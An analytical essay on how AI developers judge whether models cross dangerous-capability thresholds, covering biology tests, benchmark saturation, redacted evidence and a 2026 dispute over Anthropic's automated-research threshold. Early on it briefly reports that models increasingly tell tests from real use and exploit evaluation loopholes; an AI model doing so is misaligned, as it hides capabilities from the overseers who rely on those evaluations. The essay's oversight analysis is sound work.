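A developer first chooses the tasks. These tests all took place on a screen, so none of them measured whether a novice could physically carry out the steps. A laboratory trial would measure that, but Epoch AI points out that such a trial could overstate the danger by giving participants equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, or understate it because a real attacker may be more motivated and keep trying for longer.

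The developer must also choose how much effort to put into elicitation. Anthropic tested versions of its models without safety training, as its policy required, but the finished models scored higher on the first virology task. Prompts also affect scores. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440, which Anthropic suspected was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. Both scores were well below Anthropic's cutoff of 0.6, so the gap probably didn't affect the decision, though it might have if Opus 4 had scored 0.55.

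Models can also distort their own test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

The model version tested in an experiment with people is often not the version customers get, because a careful experiment takes weeks to organise and developers keep training the model until shortly before release. For the second virology task, Anthropic reported the best result from several versions, which is the cautious approach. For Sonnet 4's planning experiment, it had only the earlier version. Outsiders know about both choices because Anthropic disclosed them.

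### When every model passes

An easy test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails it. Passing doesn't show that the model is above the threshold, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence. Anthropic calls these tests "rule-out" evaluations, and they made up most of its tests in 2025. Once a model passes them all, the developer has lost its evidence that the model is safe and gained little evidence that it's dangerous.

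SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the virology questions with images to be hard to look up, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's rule was that a model reached the threshold on this test if it matched the experts. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten them, and Anthropic had released it without ASL-3 protections. By the time of Opus 4, the company considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish models that might be dangerous from models that weren't. Epoch AI still found the test more informative than the alternatives, partly because it covers practical know-how that textbooks leave out.

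It's often right to drop a saturated test. But a developer that drops a test when its models start to pass also discards evidence that those models may have crossed the threshold, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have kept the test if the results had been more convenient. The replacement has to be harder, so a model usually has to be more capable before its results raise concern.

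Tests that could show that a model *is* over the threshold are slow and expensive. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but wrote in February 2026 that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after the activation. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

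### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on company commitments, says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this should also have triggered safeguards against the model, the software-writing GPT-5.3-Codex, acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously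 over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. The critics Gallagher cites did not find the wording ambiguous.

When tests are too weak to show whether a model has a capability, the decision to add safeguards depends mostly on whether the company must show that the capability is present or that it is absent. Anthropic couldn't measure whether Opus 4 had the capability, so its policy required the company to assume that the model might. OpenAI couldn't properly measure autonomy, but on its reading, the extra safeguards applied only if a model had shown autonomy.

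Google DeepMind calls its early-warning thresholds "alert thresholds". In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the capability threshold itself, and that the company was speeding up work on safeguards. Saying that the model had reached the alert threshold was a fairly modest claim about its score. To check it, an outsider would need the tasks, the model's score and the score that counts as reaching the alert threshold. Even then, the outsider wouldn't know how much more capable a model must be to reach the capability threshold.

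How much of such evidence outsiders can check depends on the kind of test. They can rerun published benchmarks (here meaning question sets that a computer marks), at least on the released model with its safeguards on. Epoch AI compared the biological tests that the three companies reported for their leading models in the first half of 2025. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's, so by this standard Google DeepMind's evidence was the easiest to check and Anthropic's the hardest.

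But models also saturate benchmarks before other tests. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI found Google DeepMind's set less comprehensive than either, and found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one experiment with people for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although Epoch AI mentions an earlier one by Meta. The most informative evidence therefore came from experiments that outsiders couldn't repeat, and Epoch AI concluded that it could do little more than trust the companies' reports.

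The companies also rarely run each other's private tests. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning experiment. Two similar models can therefore end up on different sides of a threshold because their developers tested for different things.

A later case at Google raised the question of whether evaluations of a model still apply after an update to one of its modes. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations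 applied. The company later said that it had also run additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Outsiders could see the jump in performance but not which model produced it or what the additional evaluations had found.

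### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's wording about CB-1 has changed. In June 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in July it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5. In September it wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Taken literally, Anthropic went from announcing a precaution to claiming that a model had the capabilities. It may not have meant to signal a change, and it kept the same biological safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether new evidence prompted the new wording.

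The difficult judgement is now whether a model has crossed CB-2. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticizes how little evidence supports that conclusion. The determination relied heavily on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten in all, with only three on chemical weapons.

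The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation on an automated RNA design test. Human participants worked for up to two or three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (units of text), worth about $50 at the public version's price. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. Models often do better with larger budgets, so the reviewers suggested that Anthropic publish scores at several budgets. This would show whether the score was still rising at one million tokens, in which case the published figure was too low.

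They found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had assessed the model's chemical and biological capabilities before release, although the company had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other risks.

### Who gains from a low measurement

A developer's discretion in judging whether a threshold has been crossed matters more when the developer has a strong reason to avoid one answer. Under Anthropic's policy before February 2026, crossing some of the higher thresholds would have required safeguards that the company couldn't build in time, so it would have had to pause or slow down. One of these thresholds concerned state weapons programmes, and another concerned the automation of AI research.

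Karnofsky writes that this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is valuable because he was there and it doesn't flatter his employer. But it also supports his case for the new policy, which dropped the requirement and which he led the work on. GovAI lists this pressure among Anthropic's justifications for that policy. Outsiders have no comparable way to check his view that none of the calls were unreasonable.

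The pressure to stay below a threshold can bias test results even if nobody lies. Suppose there are three defensible ways to run a test, and each has an even chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the results are independent, a developer that runs all three and trusts the lowest will find the model below the threshold seven times out of eight. The staff may sincerely believe that they picked the best method. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks to stay below thresholds, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

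Lenders have long used a similar arrangement. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which limit financial measures such as the ratio of a company's debt to its earnings. The borrower calculates these measures from its own accounts and reports them. If it breaches a limit, the lender may demand early repayment or impose tighter terms, so the managers who prepare the figures have a strong reason to keep them within the limits.

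Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, tested whether borrowers try to avoid breaching the limits in their loan agreements. Using a large database of private loans, they measured how far each borrower was from its limits. Unusually many borrowers were just inside a limit and unusually few just outside it. If borrowers made no effort to avoid a breach, the two numbers should be roughly equal.

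Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the analysis and found that the result generally held, though it was sensitive to how finely they grouped the data. It also held for loans from 2000 to 2019. But they found no support for it in the most common covenant, a limit on debt relative to a standard measure of earnings. They suggest that covenants differ in how much reason and ability they give borrowers to avoid a breach. If AI thresholds differ in the same way, the ones that call for the most suspicion would be those that are both expensive for the developer to reach and easy to measure in several ways.

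Even an uncertain penalty can deter breaches. According to *Lender forbearance*, lenders seldom penalize them, yet managers still report making significant efforts to avoid them.

Clustering doesn't prove that anyone falsified the accounts, because a borrower near its limit can also pay off some debt, which is what the lender wants. Similarly, an AI developer can get a low score by removing dangerous biology from a model's training data, so that the model is less capable. It can also get one without making anyone safer, if it stops improving its prompts once the score looks comfortable.

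The loan analogy helps least with detection. Dichev and Skinner could see the pattern because they had thousands of loans with known limits, and no single borrower's figures would have revealed it. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year and often doesn't publish both the score and the threshold.

xAI did publish a numerical line. As Gallagher describes it, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule didn't cover a model built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. That looks suspicious, but an honest measurement has to land somewhere, and one result just inside the line is weak evidence of anything. If every developer published scores and lines for every model, outsiders could eventually look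 for clustering across the industry.

### When caution is cheap

Developers don't always interpret ambiguous results in the way that saves them trouble. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4 needed only ASL-2, because its uplift figure was within the limit the company had set. OpenAI could have cited its lack of definitive evidence as a reason not to add safeguards. Epoch AI criticized the tests but thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified.

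How much this shows depends on how much Anthropic gave up to be cautious. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the protections before it had a model that needed them, so they were ready when Opus 4 was. It had also changed the ASL-3 standard shortly before activating it. The new classifiers blocked only a narrow class of requests and added what the company called moderate computing costs. Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". Opus 4 went on sale with the protections in place, and the company earned some credit for being careful.

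According to Karnofsky, the 2025 activation took a long effort across many departments, and customers complained that the classifiers had blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a more recent and harsher precaution, in which the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, making the model close to useless for biologists. That launch is better evidence than the 2025 activation that Anthropic will give something up.

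Blocking biology still allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 to everyone else. In each of these cases, caution let a developer release a model while the evidence was unclear. At a threshold that requires a pause, such as those Karnofsky was worried about, caution would mean withholding the model, so these cases are weak evidence of how a developer would interpret an ambiguous test there.

Anthropic reduced this pressure in February 2026 by dropping the requirement to pause. Karnofsky expects the company to find it easier to report risks honestly when a high finding no longer has such drastic consequences. That is plausible, and it may give outsiders more candid measurements, but Anthropic is now obliged to do less when a measurement is high.

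## A threshold in dispute at Anthropic in 2026

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to report risks more honestly once a finding of high risk no longer forced it to pause. Outsiders could test this prediction on the threshold for automated AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. METR, which had seen the private figures, thought it plausible that the company had crossed it in July.

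### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company wrote in November that its newest model did not seem close to this. The dispute has been about the second, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration".

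On this route, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice a baseline rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. It compares the current rate with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest progress it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

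The wording leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. The definition counts progress that Anthropic "expects" but sets no time limit on it, so a company that thinks AI will eventually automate research could already be said to expect a doubling. The threshold also counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. Under the more cautious rule in version 2.2, a result just below the threshold would not have been enough to conclude that it hadn't been met.

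### Doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

Anthropic warns in a note that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold yearly gain, each contributes threefold. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold yearly gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra's estimate is slightly lower, at 2.5 to 3 times the usual rate.

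Finding better algorithms takes computing power as well as labour, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, using a simple economic formula in which the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. To triple that rate with the same computing power, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes, she gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises this to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

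Under the same assumptions, if AI doubled researchers' output, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall capabilities about 1.2 times as fast. A company could therefore truthfully report that its researchers had become twice as productive and still be far from the threshold.

Much of the public evidence concerns productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All of his economic models implied that, if the code was no worse or wordier than before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. But even if he was right, a doubling of output would not have come close to meeting the threshold.

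Anthropic's staff have given much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra notes that this fits well with her estimate of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since people answered with emoji reactions and may misjudge how long their work would have taken without the model.

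### From the August report to the November filing

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, describing its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic was merging, but that the company didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

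A security blogger who read the 186-page report noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction. The company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, so it depended more on estimates of how fast its models were improving.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

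The public statement described the central estimate accurately but omitted the most important detail for readers, how close that estimate was to 2. "Less than a factor of 2" fits 1.2 as well as 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic later allowed METR to publish the 1.97 figure, so commercial secrecy is a rather weak explanation for the vague wording in August, unless the figure had become less sensitive by November.

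Some of Anthropic's later statements appeared in documents for its planned share offering. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of one paragraph in the prospectus with each other and with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | The acceleration was below a factor of 2 |
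| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

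The last two statements can both be true, because Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It could expect its next models to double the old rate without thinking that Mythos 5.2 had done so. It also removed from the prospectus a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

A company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so the filings are better evidence than a blog post would be. But companies also fill these documents with warnings to protect themselves, so "may imminently meet" might have been little more than legal caution. The determination of 10 November is harder to dismiss as legal caution because it reports a decision the company had made. Still, Anthropic was about to sell shares, and some investors may have liked hearing that its research was speeding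 up. It may therefore have had a motive to declare the threshold met, although most of the pressure on developers is against doing so.

### METR's estimate

METR published two documents on 5 November, between the two amendments. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what METR called its early-warning threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not.

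The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

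Those records still gave METR a good deal of information that outsiders lacked. For each model, METR could use the date when most employees gained access. A company may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it, so a graph of public releases can miss recent progress.

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing the other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

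The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because the analysis of Anthropic's models alone understated their earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

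Outsiders also disagreed about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in the rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. He says that adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. The graph has few points, and whether the answer is above or below two depends on which line someone draws through them.

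### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher METR interviewed said staff used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

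Hiring matters here because Anthropic's definition lists headcount as a cause that doesn't count as automation. But the company only has to find it plausible that automation was substantially responsible, and METR's 80% figure would easily meet that standard, even as a rough guess.

A pseudonymous blogger responded to METR's findings with a rival explanation in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up in a similar way only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic could have doubled its rate of progress without AI automating much research.

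METR partly allows for this in its estimate, since it accepts that AI was not the main cause at first. The disagreement is about why Anthropic's progress stayed fast in 2026. OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024, which suggests that a change in training can raise the rate for a long time. METR may have had good evidence that Anthropic's case was different, but as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted the reasons. Outsiders therefore have no good way to choose between the competing explanations.

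The 80% figure causes another problem. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes alone would then have raised the rate to nearly 1.2 times the old one. On these figures, Anthropic was moving at twice its historical rate but only 1.7 times the rate it could have expected without AI. The definition requires a doubling on both comparisons, so a strict reader could conclude that Anthropic had not met the threshold. That reading may be too strict. If Anthropic had meant to exclude every other cause from the comparison, it would hardly have needed a separate condition allowing automation to be responsible for only a substantial part of the doubling.

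### Why a sharp line cannot settle the matter

An acceleration of 1.97 falls short of two by about eleven days of progress a year at the old rate. On the figures in Anthropic's worked example, a developer moving at 1.97 times the baseline would make a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. That difference would not determine whether anyone was safe, and it would be strange for the company's duties to depend on it.

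No one could measure the difference between 1.97 and 2 either. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and a rough calculation that treats it as a skewed bell curve centred on 1.9 puts about 40% of the probability above 2. METR would need an interval roughly twenty times narrower to tell the two values apart, even ignoring its doubts about which models and assumptions to use. More careful work might narrow the interval somewhat, but one company trains too few models in a year to provide that precision.

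Version 3.4 has no explicit rule for an estimate whose range spans the threshold. If Anthropic needed good evidence that the rate had doubled, it was entitled to say in July that the threshold had not been met. If it had to treat the threshold as met unless it could rule out a doubling, it should have said that the threshold had been met, because it had called a doubling plausible in its own private report. The choice between these standards matters more than small refinements to the estimate.

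The word "expect" also weakens the case for a simple no. A company that measures 1.97 and thinks its research is still speeding up should expect to pass two soon. Anthropic could answer that it thought its estimate was probably too high, or that it did not expect the acceleration to continue. But the public report did not include enough information for readers to tell which answer Anthropic would have given.

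### What readers of public documents could conclude

On 1 September 2026, someone relying on public documents would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold. The documents showed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, that the company's task tests had saturated, and that it estimated the speed-up at less than two times. They gave no reason to think the figure was as high as 1.97. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Later in September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

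By 6 November, a reader could no longer be confident that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. METR had called a crossing in July plausible, estimated that progress had roughly doubled by October, and disclosed how near the private August figures were to the threshold. Anthropic had also written that it might meet the threshold imminently. But the reader would also have known that most of the researchers who had seen the private evidence leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. The reader could fairly have concluded that July was too close to call and that a crossing had become more likely by October.

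Cotra went further, writing on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's study and the company's policy. She argued that progress had been about twice as fast for a year and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. She works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version, so she was relying on public documents, though with unusually good background knowledge. Her conclusion is reasonable if METR's central estimate is enough to meet the test. It is less secure if the doubling itself must be well established, or if one takes the 1.7 calculation seriously.

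By 11 November, Anthropic had stated plainly in its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August report. The new system card stated that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, so someone who read only that document would not have learned that the company had. Both statements were correct, but neither document specified which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

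The November determination also left the July question open. By November, Anthropic had four more months of progress to consider, and it relied on forecasts, so the answer could have been no in July and yes in November.

It is also unclear what changed Anthropic's mind. METR's work may have influenced the company, or both may have been reacting to the same data. Anthropic made its determination five days after METR's reports, but it had warned of an imminent crossing before METR published anything. It must also have seen METR's text before publication, because it had the right to redact it.

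### The case for redaction

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material included forecasts of metrics for future models. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Full publication might not have ended the dispute, but it would have let others argue about the relevant evidence.

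According to Anthropic, the purpose was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This argument is serious, because if automated research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it could increase the danger. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and helping competitors to speed up would have worked against that.

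But the safety and commercial reasons favour hiding the same material, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. The argument for hiding it is also stronger for some details than for others. A description of how Anthropic uses its models to improve training could help a competitor. The company's forecast for a single ratio, or its own estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI, would seem to reveal much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all. He also wanted Congress to see the full version, which would let someone other than Anthropic's chosen evaluator check the evidence without giving it to other developers.

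For now, outsiders are relying on METR. It received free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but it takes no payment from the company and kept control of its methods and conclusions. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic in public. This gives outsiders good reason to trust its account, but METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Acting on a forecast

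Anthropic had a good reason not to wait until it could observe a doubling. As it told investors, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score measures a model only after the research that produced it has finished, and it takes several models to establish a faster trend. Anthropic had already failed to notice one acceleration until after it happened. A company that waits for clear proof may not begin adding safeguards until AI is already doing much of the work they are meant to control.

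The precautions also take time, and Anthropic's target date for most of its planned security improvements is July 2027.

On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A rule that required firm measurements would therefore become less useful as models became more capable.

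When a decision relies on forecasts, outsiders lose most of their ability to check it. METR could examine the scores behind an observed trend and say that it disagreed with Anthropic's description. But a forecast made sincerely and carefully can still be wrong, and it may be a year before anyone knows. Anthropic could just as easily have used a more cautious forecast to avoid the determination. Publishing the forecast with a date and a range would help, because outsiders could then compare it with the models that followed, even if the reasoning behind it stayed private.

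### What the determination required

The determination did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Most of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold were already goals on its Roadmap. It had finished the jailbreak goal before the determination, and the monitoring goal was due on 1 January 2027 whether or not the company met the threshold. It also plans to report on the status of these measures, subject to external review. According to a note in the policy, the list of planned measures summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no new ones.

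Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team or its own most privileged employees, including its chief executive, could not misuse or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. But Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone.

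One provision of Anthropic's policy could require the company to delay development. It applies if Anthropic has developed or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The expectation behind the November determination might satisfy the first condition, depending on how soon Anthropic expects those models. The second condition is much harder to satisfy because Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased work, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such a provision applies. Anthropic did delay its next model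 later in November, but the determination alone did not require the delay.

The external review requirement has a similar gap. Anthropic must arrange a review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. But it based its determination on future models, and it had just said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. If no model in its next report meets the threshold, Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold as a company but does not have to arrange a review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

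The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new report every three to six months, so the next is due by the middle of February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The company told investors in November that it was still evaluating the implications of having met this threshold and that further reports would follow.

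## How to tell whether a threshold or a promise was rewritten

The argument about Anthropic's research threshold was partly about what the definition meant, and Anthropic had edited that definition a few months earlier. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or only doubling researchers' productivity, and it issued version 3.1 to clarify that it meant capabilities. Doubling the rate for capabilities is much harder, so anyone who had thought version 3.0 meant productivity would think Anthropic had raised the threshold a great deal. Anthropic wrote that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, which is true if it had meant capabilities all along.

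An edit like this is the easiest redefinition to catch, because anyone with both versions can compare them. But a developer can also reinterpret the same words, change the test it uses to apply them, or move a promise into another document.

### Which changes leave a trace

A developer can reinterpret its framework without changing the text. In February 2026, OpenAI explained that it read its rule on autonomous models more narrowly than its critics did, but it left the framework unchanged. Outsiders learned of that reading because the critics had accused the company of breaking the rule. People also disagreed about whether "insiders" in Anthropic's security standard included staff at the cloud companies whose data centres run Anthropic's models, or only Anthropic's own employees and contractors. Comparing versions of a framework can't settle such disagreements. Any evidence will be in replies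 to critics, system cards and statements to reporters.

A changed test can be harder still to notice. Anthropic's first policy named some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic later used different tasks, which it thought gave a stronger test, without amending the policy, so nobody could have discovered the switch by reading it. Anthropic disclosed the change in October 2024, in a review of the policy's first year, and conceded that one could read the old policy as requiring an amendment.

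Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) expressly allows the company to change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous capability. In the previous version, Google said it might respond to a model still far from that capability by adding more assessments. Changing a badly set threshold can be sensible. But the framework doesn't give the scores that trigger an alert, so outsiders would learn of a change only if Google reported it.

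Readers who know where to look can trace a promise that moves to another document. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected its security audits to include periodic testing by well-known outside experts. Zhu found the nearest successor in a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which says more vaguely that the company's controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed. Anthropic didn't mention the move in its account of version 3.0. The compliance document has its own changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

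### Zhu's count of silent changes

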